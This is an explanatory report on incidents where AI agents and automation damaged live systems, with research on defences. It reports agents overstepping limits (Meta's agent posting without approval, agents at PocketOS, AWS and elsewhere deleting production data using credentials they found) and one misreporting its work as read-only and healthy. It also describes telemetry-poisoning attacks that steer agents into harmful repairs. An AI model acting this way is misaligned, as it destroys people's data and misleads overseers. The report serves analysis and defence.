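The reset fits the 5 March outage well, because that change had skipped the approval process. It may not have stopped the engineer who followed the wiki advice. Two reviewers who consulted the same page would have found that the change agreed with it, and an AI safeguard with access to the wiki might have done the same. How well review works also depends on how much reviewers themselves rely on AI, which researchers have studied in experiments. A fixed limit on how much of the site one change can affect would have helped even if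 everyone believed the page. Amazon does not seem to have published the reset's results.

### The answer that Meta's agent posted without approval

The Information first reported the Meta incident, based on internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent resembled OpenClaw, an open-source program that can carry out tasks for its user. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was meant to see the agent's answer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking.

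An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for about two hours company and user data were open to employees who were not authorised to see them. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta* identifies the person who followed the advice as the one who had asked the question, while The Verge refers only to "an employee".

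Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". Clayton also said that the agent had only answered a question, that a human could have answered it just as badly, and that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

Colleagues often give each other wrong answers on forums too, but The Verge says a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it. A human can also explain how they know something, for instance that they made the same change last week and it worked. If Techzine is right about who followed the advice, expecting that person to have "known better" is a weak safeguard, because people usually ask questions on a forum when they don't know the answer.

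The agent gave a wrong answer and posted it without authorisation, and the unauthorised post may have been the less important mistake. Without it, the engineer who started the agent might have read the answer first and caught the error. But an engineer who needed an agent to analyse the question might also have passed the answer on unchanged.

Labelling the answer didn't help. The post had a disclaimer in its footer, and Clayton said the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew they were dealing with a bot. Such a label identifies the author, but it looks the same on right and wrong answers. If an agent's last 100 answers all had that footer and 95 were correct, an employee who had read them would have learned mostly that such answers are right.

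Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, points out in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent could cause the breach without privileged access because a human trusted it. The harm an AI adviser can do depends on what the people who follow its advice can change, which weakens the usual assurance that it is safe because it cannot change the system itself. Meta's agent could also post to the forum on its own, and this modest write access let its mistake reach more people.

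An exposure like this is also harder to detect than an outage, because every request may succeed at normal speed while the wrong people can read a database. The usual metrics then look healthy, whereas stalled payments would trigger an alert. Meta has not said who noticed the exposure. Someone may have noticed it at once and needed two hours to close the access, or it may have gone unnoticed for most of that time.

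The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made data public. Finding no suspicious reads is strong evidence that nobody misused the data only if the systems logged every read. The word "mishandled" also leaves open whether someone without permission looked at the data and did nothing further with it.

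### What neither company has published

The table follows each case from the source of the advice to the discovery of the harm.

| Link | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An outdated internal wiki | Unpublished |
| Inference | An AI tool drew inaccurate advice from the wiki | An agent analysed a colleague's question and got the answer wrong |
| Presentation | Unpublished | A forum post with an AI disclaimer, which the agent published without approval |
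| Trust | An engineer followed the advice, for unpublished reasons | An employee knew the answer came from a bot and followed it without enough checks |
| Action | An unspecified "user error" with a broader impact than it should have had | An unspecified step that opened data to employees without authorisation |
| Detection | Unpublished | Unpublished; the exposure lasted about two hours |

Neither company has published the advice or the resulting change, so outsiders can't tell whether a trial on a small part of the system would have revealed the problem, or whether an expert would have spotted the error at a glance. The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026) says Meta has not disclosed how much data was exposed, what kind, or how many engineers could see it. It reports that Meta revoked the unintended permissions and reviewed its procedures for deploying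 agents, two responses that would fit almost any cause.

It is unclear what kind of AI was involved at Amazon. The company's statement refers to "an AI tool", but Roytburg quotes the same passage with "an agent". An agent might have searched the wiki and chosen the outdated page by itself, in which case Amazon would need to change how its AI selects and dates its sources. A simpler tool might have received the page from the engineer, who may then have had a chance to notice its age.

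## Automation that acted on false signals

In the Amazon and Meta incidents, a person followed bad advice. Software can do similar harm on its own if it acts on false telemetry. Unlike missing telemetry, a false record looks like evidence, so nothing obvious stops the software from acting on it. False records can be accidental, as in the October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Security researchers have also used deliberately false records to steer AI agents into harmful repairs.

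### Health checks and automatic failover

A health check is a short test that a monitoring program runs regularly on a server. If the server fails the check, the load balancer stops sending it customers' requests. Cloud providers divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that should fail independently. If too many checks fail in one zone, automatic failover moves its traffic to the others.

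This automation treats a failed check as a diagnosis that the server is broken. That diagnosis is usually right, but a check can also fail because the network lost the test message or the checking program is overloaded.

A wrong diagnosis does little harm if it affects one server. Suppose a shop has 30 servers spread evenly over three zones, each server can handle 100 requests a second, and customers send 2,400 a second. The shop needs 24 servers, so it can lose six. But if failover removes a whole zone, the remaining 20 servers can handle only 2,000 requests a second, and at least 400 fail every second even though all 30 servers work.

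### Working servers removed at AWS

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a case in its Northern Virginia region in which automation acted on false signals. The disruption began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, when a bug in AWS's automation emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database service. Programs use that record to find the service's network address, so they could no longer connect to the database.

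Engineers had restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but the system that manages Amazon's physical servers, which depends on DynamoDB, did not recover until 5:28 a.m. Customers could then launch virtual servers again, although many requests still failed. A backlog of network settings had built up by then, so a new server could be running before it received the settings it needed to communicate.

The health-checking system for AWS's Network Load Balancer put new servers into service before they had received their settings. Some checks then failed even though the load balancer's machines and the servers behind them were healthy. The next check often succeeded, so the automation kept removing and restoring working capacity. AWS does not specify whether the new servers were sending or receiving the checks. In either case, a failed check showed that a message had not got through, which does not establish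 that a server was broken.

The alternating results also put more load on the health-checking system. It slowed down, and the delays triggered failover between zones. Customers whose remaining servers could not carry their traffic saw more connection errors.

| Pacific time, 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | Connection errors begin on some load balancers |
| 6:21 a.m. | The system that delivers network settings slows down under its backlog |
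| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects the health-check problem |
| 7:04 a.m. | Failed checks start to trigger the termination of servers used by Lambda, which runs customers' code |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover, and healthy capacity returns |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings arrive at normal speed again |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

The automation was conventional and followed fixed rules; it was not a language model. Engineers stopped the connection errors by keeping the automation from acting on the false diagnosis, an hour before the network settings were arriving normally. This left them without automatic failover for four and a half hours, during which they would have had to respond to a real failure themselves.

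A service's recovery time depended partly on what the automation had done to it. The load balancer had only taken servers out of use, so they could return immediately. AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials, was working normally by 9:59. Lambda had lost servers entirely when launching new ones was still difficult, and did not regain enough capacity until 11:27.

False information can be worse than none, as an AWS outage showed. AWS's support site was designed to bypass the system that supplies account information if that system stopped responding. During the outage, the system instead responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

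### False values that pass the usual tests

False inputs also cause outages in the networks that connect data centres. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied every major outage over five years in one large cloud provider's network. More than a third began when the program that chooses routes for traffic received false information about the network.

In one of these outages, a faulty update caused some programs to report on their region before all its routers had replied. The resulting map left out about a third of the network's available capacity. The routing program found the best routes on that map, but those routes could not carry all the traffic, and the network became congested. The map had passed the engineers' safety checks, which rejected an empty map or one with an empty region.

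A similar gap in safety checks let automation cause an outage at Google in December 2020. An old part of a quota system wrongly reported that the company's User ID Service was using no resources, so automation reduced the service's quota. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a reported load of zero, according to a statement quoted by SecurityWeek.

A check for impossible values cannot catch a false value that would be reasonable on another day. Krentsel and colleagues therefore compare the routing program's inputs with independent measurements from the routers. The number of bytes leaving one end of a cable should roughly match the number arriving at the other. If only a few counters disagree, they are probably wrong, but if counters all along a route disagree with the reported traffic, the report is probably wrong.

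This comparison ran alongside a live network for four weeks but was not allowed to change anything. It caught the one false input known to have occurred and raised no false alarms. One incident is weak evidence that it would catch most others, although in simulations it also detected every case where the reported demand was off by 5% or more. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem, because at one check every five minutes it would produce about three false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore them.

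### Logs that contain an outsider's explanation

People can also create false telemetry deliberately. When a request fails, a program often logs part of what the user sent, such as a username that doesn't exist. The log accurately records that text, but the user can send anything. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that a language model reading such logs should therefore treat them as untrusted input.

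In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested what an outsider could do to AIOps, the use of AI to run computer systems, by planting text in telemetry. Their attacker has no special access and doesn't know how the target works or which AI model it uses. The attacker can only send text through the public website or interface and hope that some of it ends up in the telemetry. The text gives a plausible but false cause for an incident and a matching repair that would weaken the system's security.

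The researchers attacked three test applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs, two older OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three kinds of harmful repair, and tried each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. On average, the agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of trials. Each proposal counted as a success, but in a system where a person has to approve repairs, the attacker would still need that approval.

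The attack succeeded least often against the hotel service, at 82%, because the outsider's text reached the telemetry only as part of web addresses, which garbled it. The most successful harmful repair was rolling a program back to an older version with a known security hole, which an agent could easily mistake for an ordinary rollback like the one that fixes the payment service.

The agents also made the false explanation more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. A reader who checked the version would have found it correct, even though the diagnosed cause was false.

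Ordinary prompt injection, which uses hidden text to make a model abandon its task, failed every time in a comparison on the social network. The agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of those runs. The false explanations worked better because they seemed to help the agent do its job. Zhao and colleagues advise treating telemetry as data and keeping it separate from instructions. This should help against planted commands, but a false explanation can still mislead an agent that treats it as data.

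### Later models and commercial products

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 with logs that contained commands disguised as repair instructions. The test program intercepted the commands before they ran. When the models had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When told only to investigate, Llama issued it in 30.0% of trials and the other models in less than 2%.

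Models sometimes issued risky commands even when they recognised an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 71.9% of trials, but in 19.4% it issued a different command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous. On harmless logs, Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Some of these logs described completed repairs, which could cause an outage if an agent repeated them, even without an attacker.

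Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, a commercial product, had this weakness too. The security company Tenable found that outsiders could plant text in the logs the assistant reads, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*. When a user asked the assistant to explain such a log, it displayed a link to a phishing page. Google has since fixed the problem.

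AWS says its DevOps Agent's tools cannot change resources, except to open tickets and support cases, but warns that tools customers add may lack the same security controls. It also makes customers responsible for ensuring that the agent's data sources are trustworthy. This is hard for a public online shop, because any visitor can cause an error that ends up in its logs.

### What cleaning the text can and cannot do

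Existing filters missed most planted telemetry in tests. Pasquini and colleagues tried three filters on their false explanations; two caught none and the third caught 15%. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, although both detected the same texts outside a log.

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing the outsider's text instead of trying to judge it. Before the agent is deployed, their program sends a marker through every public entry point it can find and records where the marker appears in the telemetry. It then replaces whatever outsiders write in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that 50 errors involved one user. When they repeated their attacks with this defence, none succeeded.

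The defence can miss an entry point that the preparation did not find, or a log message with no regular structure. It might also hide useful evidence. In a test without attacks, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it, which suggests little harm. But the test's 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, neither of which depends on what a customer sent. Five of the tasks were never solved, with or without the defence. Claude found the cause of Anthropic's New Year's Eve outage by examining the failing requests, and a similar investigation could suffer if the defence had replaced their contents.

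Cleaning text would not have helped AWS. Its health checks produced false failures without any text from an outsider.

### Second signals and limits on action

An independent second signal can help in both situations. Before removing a server that has failed a check, automation could see whether the server is still answering customers. An agent could likewise test whether the supposed incompatibility exists before it installs a different version of a web server.

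The second signal must not share a source with the first. Two health checkers that depend on the same network settings can both be wrong when those settings arrive late. In the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, the attacker's failed requests put the false explanation in the log and raised the error count that triggered the agent, so an agent that compared the two would have found that they matched.

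If the second signal is also wrong, a limit on automatic action can still reduce the harm. Several widely used systems have such limits:

- Envoy's *Panic threshold* describes a rule in Envoy, a program that distributes requests. If fewer than half of the servers appear available, by default it ignores their health status and sends traffic either to all of them or to none, as the operator has chosen.
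- Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, treats all servers as healthy if all of them appear unhealthy. AWS explains that an application may fail its health checks and still be able to serve users.
- Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, waits five minutes by default before moving work off a machine it cannot reach. If many machines in a zone seem to have failed, it moves work more slowly in large clusters and stops moving it in small ones, according to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

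Making automation wait before it acts helps with failures like those at AWS, where the next check often reversed the last one. It doesn't help when someone has planted a false explanation in the log, because the explanation is still there after the wait.

After the outage, AWS said it was adding a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger failover, but it did not give the limit. A rule that kept at least half the servers in service would not have protected the shop with 30 servers, because losing one zone still leaves 20. A better limit would depend on the load. The shop needs 24 servers for its 2,400 requests, so automation should remove no more than six.

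Such a limit need not cost anything even when the diagnosis is right. If ten servers have really failed and automation removes only six, four broken servers stay among the 24 in use and lose 400 requests a second. Removing all ten leaves 20 servers for 2,400 requests, so at least 400 fail anyway, and the overload may make matters worse. (The limit would do more harm if the broken servers gave customers wrong answers instead of errors.)

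Limiting the number of servers helps less against an attacker, who may need to weaken only one. Limiting the actions the agent can take matters more. Shah recommends letting an agent read freely, requiring a person's approval for changes, and blocking direct use of the command line and changes to access permissions.

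## AI agents that deleted production systems to fix a problem

An agent that can change a system can often delete it too, sometimes along with the backups. In 2025 and 2026, several coding agents erased live databases or files while trying to repair, inspect or tidy something small. They acted on assumptions they could have checked with one query or a page of documentation. No attacker or false telemetry is known to have misled them.

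Production is the live system that customers use. Engineers test changes in a separate copy, often called staging, where mistakes should do no harm.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder published a long account the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, this is what happened:

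1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match what the system expected.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage area at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It looked for a token, a string of characters that gives a program permission to act, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
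4. It used the token to send a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control Railway's services. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

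### The beliefs that nobody tested

There is no public evidence that the agent diagnosed the cause of the symptom before attempting a repair. Some databases store their passwords in the volume when they first start, so developers sometimes fix a password mismatch in a test system by deleting the volume and starting again. The agent may have been following this practice, but this is a guess.

The repair would have been safe and useful only if four things were true.

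| Untested belief | What is known | Check that would have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the volume will fix the mismatch | Nothing published connects the two | Find out which credentials differ, and why |
| The deletion will affect only staging | The volume held production data | List the environments that use the volume |
| The token is meant for this kind of work | PocketOS made it for managing domains, but it covered the whole account | Look up the token's scope, or ask its owner |
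| Someone can undo a mistake | The API deleted volumes at once, with no undo | Read the documentation for the delete command |

The agent stated only the second belief, in an explanation it wrote afterwards. Its actions imply the others, but it may never have considered them.

The agent could easily have checked its second belief, that the deletion would affect only staging. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and gives a query for looking up an instance. The agent's command named a volume but no environment, so the agent had no reason to expect the deletion to be limited to staging. The same page warns that deleting a volume permanently removes all its data.

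People had made similar assumptions. Crane did not know that the token could delete volumes, or that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had made much the same mistake. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer used the same API command to delete one of them, which held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, because the 48-hour period for undoing deletions applied only to those made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Railway's support staff therefore already knew that customers could not undo deletions made through the API.

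### How much data PocketOS recovered

Published reports disagree about what PocketOS lost. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported on 28 April that significant gaps remained in the data. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, treated the data from the months since the old backup as permanently lost.

Both reports match Crane's first post, which soon went out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing that Railway had recovered the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back, while Tom's Hardware says only that the recovery appears complete. PocketOS therefore probably got its whole database back after about three days. Any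 bookings that customers entered in the meantime would presumably have needed merging into it.

Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the delete command made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. If so, the dashboard was misleading, and it was reasonable for Crane to believe that the recent backups were gone.

Other customers may not get such a rescue. In *Production FUP*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the company's support bot told a customer that Railway keeps no automatic infrastructure-level snapshots of volumes, which seems to conflict with the disaster backups. In *Recover deleted rows from SQLite on Railway Volume*, another customer learned that Railway offers no data recovery after users' own actions.

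### Agent, cloud provider or founder

Crane blames Cursor and, even more, Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advisory, so the systems that receive a model's commands have to enforce the limits. The rule that the agent later quoted supports this conclusion, because it prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume violates the rule's intent but not its wording, and nobody can list every dangerous command in advance.

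Crane complains that Railway deleted a production volume without confirmation, stored backups with the data they were supposed to protect, and gave every token full power. Abdelwahab disputes the last point. Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but PocketOS had a token that covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest to create.

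A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, presumably for its live services too, and none of these three narrower types can limit a token to managing domains. With a project token that covered production, the agent might still have deleted the same volume.

Critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. That describes the agent's actions fairly, but an agent can use a token in any file it can read, whether or not anyone meant to share it. Commenters on Hacker News also objected that PocketOS's status notice attributed the outage to a service provider, although the company's own tool had started it.

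This incident had several root causes. PocketOS could have removed the token or kept a recent backup elsewhere, and Railway could have made API deletions reversible. The agent's bad decision was also a cause, but neither company could count on preventing every such decision. Tom's Hardware had seen no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says that the company has since changed the API so that customers can reverse API deletions for 48 hours. This change has already led to a smaller diagnostic mistake. In August 2026, the user meirelon saw that deleted volumes still appeared in the list and reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the deletions were failing. The deletions had worked, but the volumes were still within the 48-hour period. The user had kept repeating the command, and an agent could easily do the same.

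### What Kiro deleted at Amazon

An agent at AWS also seems to have chosen deletion as a fix in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers allowed the coding agent Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed.

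Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 AWS regions. Amazon told The Decoder that the region is in mainland China. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

Amazon's account and the Financial Times's overlap considerably. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, who did not need a second person's approval. In its statements, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it has since made peer review mandatory for access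 to production.

Kiro's permissions allowed it to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it chose to. An agent chooses its own repair, whereas an ordinary script deletes only what someone programmed it to delete. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, which is true only in the sense that either could have had the same permissions.

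The public record does not show what problem the engineers had asked Kiro to solve, what it had diagnosed, or whether the diagnosis was right. Deleting and recreating an environment can be a good repair if engineers have a complete, tested way to rebuild it. Based on what Amazon and the Financial Times have published, Kiro might have misdiagnosed the fault, or it might have diagnosed it correctly but underestimated how long the rebuild would take.

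The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon first said the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

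### An inspection command that emptied databases

In at least two cases in 2026, an agent erased a database by running `prisma migrate diff`, a command whose name suggests that it only compares things. Prisma is a tool for managing the structure of databases, and it records each change of structure in a file called a migration. To work out what the database should look like, older versions replay all the migrations in a disposable database called the shadow database.

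*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. If someone enters the live database's address in the shadow database field, Prisma wipes the live database.

Claude Code wiped the production database at Wisp, a small software company. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the agent took production credentials from a file that a developer had left behind after an earlier debugging session. It gave Prisma the production address as both the database to inspect and the shadow database. Just before running the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only". Afterwards it reported that production was completely healthy and that it had changed nothing.

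Claude Opus 5 made the same mistake on 28 July, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer had given it direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair the database's structure by itself. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that a command Claude ran reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then rebuilt the tables from an outdated set of migrations, so it did not recreate two tables that were missing from that set. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site.

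In both cases, the agent could have compared the two addresses before running the command. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for both. A database account with read-only access would also have protected the data, because the database would have rejected the command to drop the tables. An agent that describes its work as read-only can still delete data if its credentials allow it.

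Madden argues that such cases are failures of tools rather than agents. He works for Prisma and is promoting a new version that has no shadow database, but people do make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes wiping a production database this way and does not mention an agent. Madden also points out that error messages sometimes name the option that overrides a safety check, and an agent trying to get a command to finish may add it. He also cites an agent at Replit, an AI coding service, that wiped a production database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

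### Clean-ups that reached the live system

Agents also delete live data when they clean up after an earlier mistake. In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to AWS. He was using Terraform, which builds cloud systems from written instructions and lists what it has built in a state file.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes leaving the Terraform state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started building everything again. He noticed, stopped it, and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file and did not notice that Claude had unpacked it and replaced the current one with it. Claude then chose `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, as "cleaner and simpler". The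 file now listed the production system of an online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work.

Fortune (2026) names a small set-up mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the whole deletion. If Claude had run the same command with the laptop's own state file, it would probably have removed only duplicates. The command became dangerous when the older, more complete record was restored.

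Claude used the command because Terraform had created these resources. Grigorev found this logical and didn't intervene. But Terraform had also created the production system, so the same reason would have justified deleting it. Terraform can list what it would delete beforehand, and that list would have included the production database. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One restored table had 1,943,200 rows.

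Later cases also involved agents that misjudged which files were disposable:

- In August 2026, Claude tested a script that was supposed to prevent dangerous deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the script correctly identified the developer's home directory as something it must not delete. The clean-up after the test then deleted that directory, because it reused the same variable. The developer recovered most of the data.
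- In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files while rebuilding a test copy. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that 614 folders in the copy were only links to the real files. The agent's script followed links that it should have removed. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script did protect some linked folders, but not those nested deeper.

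In both cases the agent had taken precautions against deleting the wrong thing, so a general instruction to be careful might not have helped much. Running the clean-up script on a few dummy files with one nested link would have taken almost no effort and could have exposed the second error.

A widely reported case from October 2026 is too uncertain to include with these. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) repeats anonymous claims in a Swedish newspaper that an agent had erased a finished television season. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports TV4's denial.

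### What an agent's confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its actions. It replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive command nobody asked for, had not understood what it was doing, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this reply as the agent's admission of its failures.

The agent's answer is better treated as another explanation that needs checking. The agent wrote it after the deletion, with the safety rules available to quote, in reply to a question that made clear something had gone badly wrong. In that situation, it was likely to apologize and list the rules it had broken, whatever led to the deletion. It could write "I guessed" whether it had considered the environment and guessed wrong or had never considered it, so the confession is weak evidence for one over the other.

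A log of the agent's actions could verify parts of the confession, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume, but not that it "guessed". The confession also omits what the agent thought had caused the credential mismatch and why it thought deleting storage would fix it, which an investigator would most want to know.

A quick admission can still be useful as an alert. In the July case, Claude Opus 5 told the developer within minutes that it had destroyed the database. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and lecture notes while updating page numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reports that Claude left a note listing the missing files and asking whether the professor could restore them from Dropbox, and that the restore worked. In both cases Claude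 reported damage that the owner could check immediately, whereas Crane had asked for a motive.

Wisp had no such warning. Its agent had reported that the database was healthy, and the company learned of the loss from a user who logged in and received a new account. A false report can make recovery harder, because the service keeps running and new data accumulates in the empty database.

Wisp's engineers found nothing in the application logs or recent code changes, so they turned to the database's own records. The only three users left had all signed up after the suspected time of the wipe. The database had counted almost no deleted rows and its statistics showed that the tables were new, so someone had dropped and recreated the tables rather than deleting their rows in bulk. Prisma's list of past migrations was gone too, but a set of tables that Prisma did not manage had survived, which pointed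 to a Prisma command.

The engineers then searched nearly 2,000 saved Claude Code sessions and found the command, timestamped 14:32:39. The first new account in the empty database was created 72 seconds later, at 14:33:51. Two independent records therefore supported the same explanation, and neither relied on the agent's description of what it had done.

The transcript also contained the agent's remark that its checks were read-only. Wisp takes this as proof that the agent believed they were, which goes a little too far because the remark is also generated text. But the agent wrote it before the database was wiped, so knowing the outcome cannot have influenced it. The remark is therefore better evidence of what led to the command than anything the agent could have written afterwards. Wisp was lucky to have the transcript, because the only copy was an ordinary file on a developer's computer,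 and an agent that can delete a database may also be able to delete that file.

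## Testing a repair and undoing it

Agents that repair live systems will sometimes be wrong, so it helps to be able to reverse their mistakes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that repairs cloud services without human approval but may only make changes it can undo. Under its safety rule, called transactional no-regression, the system restores the earlier state if a repair leaves the service worse than before.

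### The undo-and-retry loop

STRATUS consists of four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, both with read-only access. A third carries out repairs and a fourth undoes them. To compare the service before and after a repair, STRATUS calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

The weights are positive numbers, and a total crash counts as infinitely severe. A repair then proceeds as follows:

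1. The repair agent takes a lock, which stops the other agents from changing anything, and records the state of the system and its severity.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands, rehearsing them first where the platform allows.
3. STRATUS calculates the severity again and keeps the changes if the score is the same or lower.
4. If the score has risen, the undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest.
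5. STRATUS checks that the original alert has cleared, that users' requests succeed and that every component is healthy. If any check fails, it tries another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves work off a machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program. Severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state. The scores in between, which the paper calls "hidden", are hidden only from the other agents, so customers would still experience the service at a severity of 30.

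The undo agent relies on Kubernetes, which keeps a description of how the system should be set up and continually adjusts the system to match. STRATUS saves the old description before each change and can restore it. It refuses destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

### Results on AIOpsLab and ITBench

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two collections of failures in small cloud systems. With GPT-4o, it solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69.2%), while the next best agent solved 46.2%. On ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent.

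The ITBench score overstates how well STRATUS repairs faults. ITBench counts a problem as solved when its alert clears, and Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a script that only keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of the 18. In eight of the problems, the injected fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected program. If those eight are among the nine it solved, as seems likely, STRATUS repaired only one fault that a restart didn't clear.

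The AIOpsLab result is better evidence, because the researchers also ran STRATUS with parts of the loop removed. With a single attempt, it solved 2 of the 13 problems. With retries but no undo, so that each attempt inherited the changes made by the last, it solved 3. With both retries and undo, it solved 9. Failed repairs apparently make a system harder to repair, so much of the value of undo is that the next attempt starts without the damage they caused. Using both took an average of about 13 and a half minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. Thirteen problems and one old model are limited evidence, but the difference between 3 and 9 is large.

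### Newer tests of repair

SREGym contains 90 problems and counts a repair as successful only if the fault is gone and the service is healthy. Success rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5% in runs without background noise (brief, unrelated disturbances). STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but its rate fell to 61.1% in runs with noise. Agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, even when it was noise.

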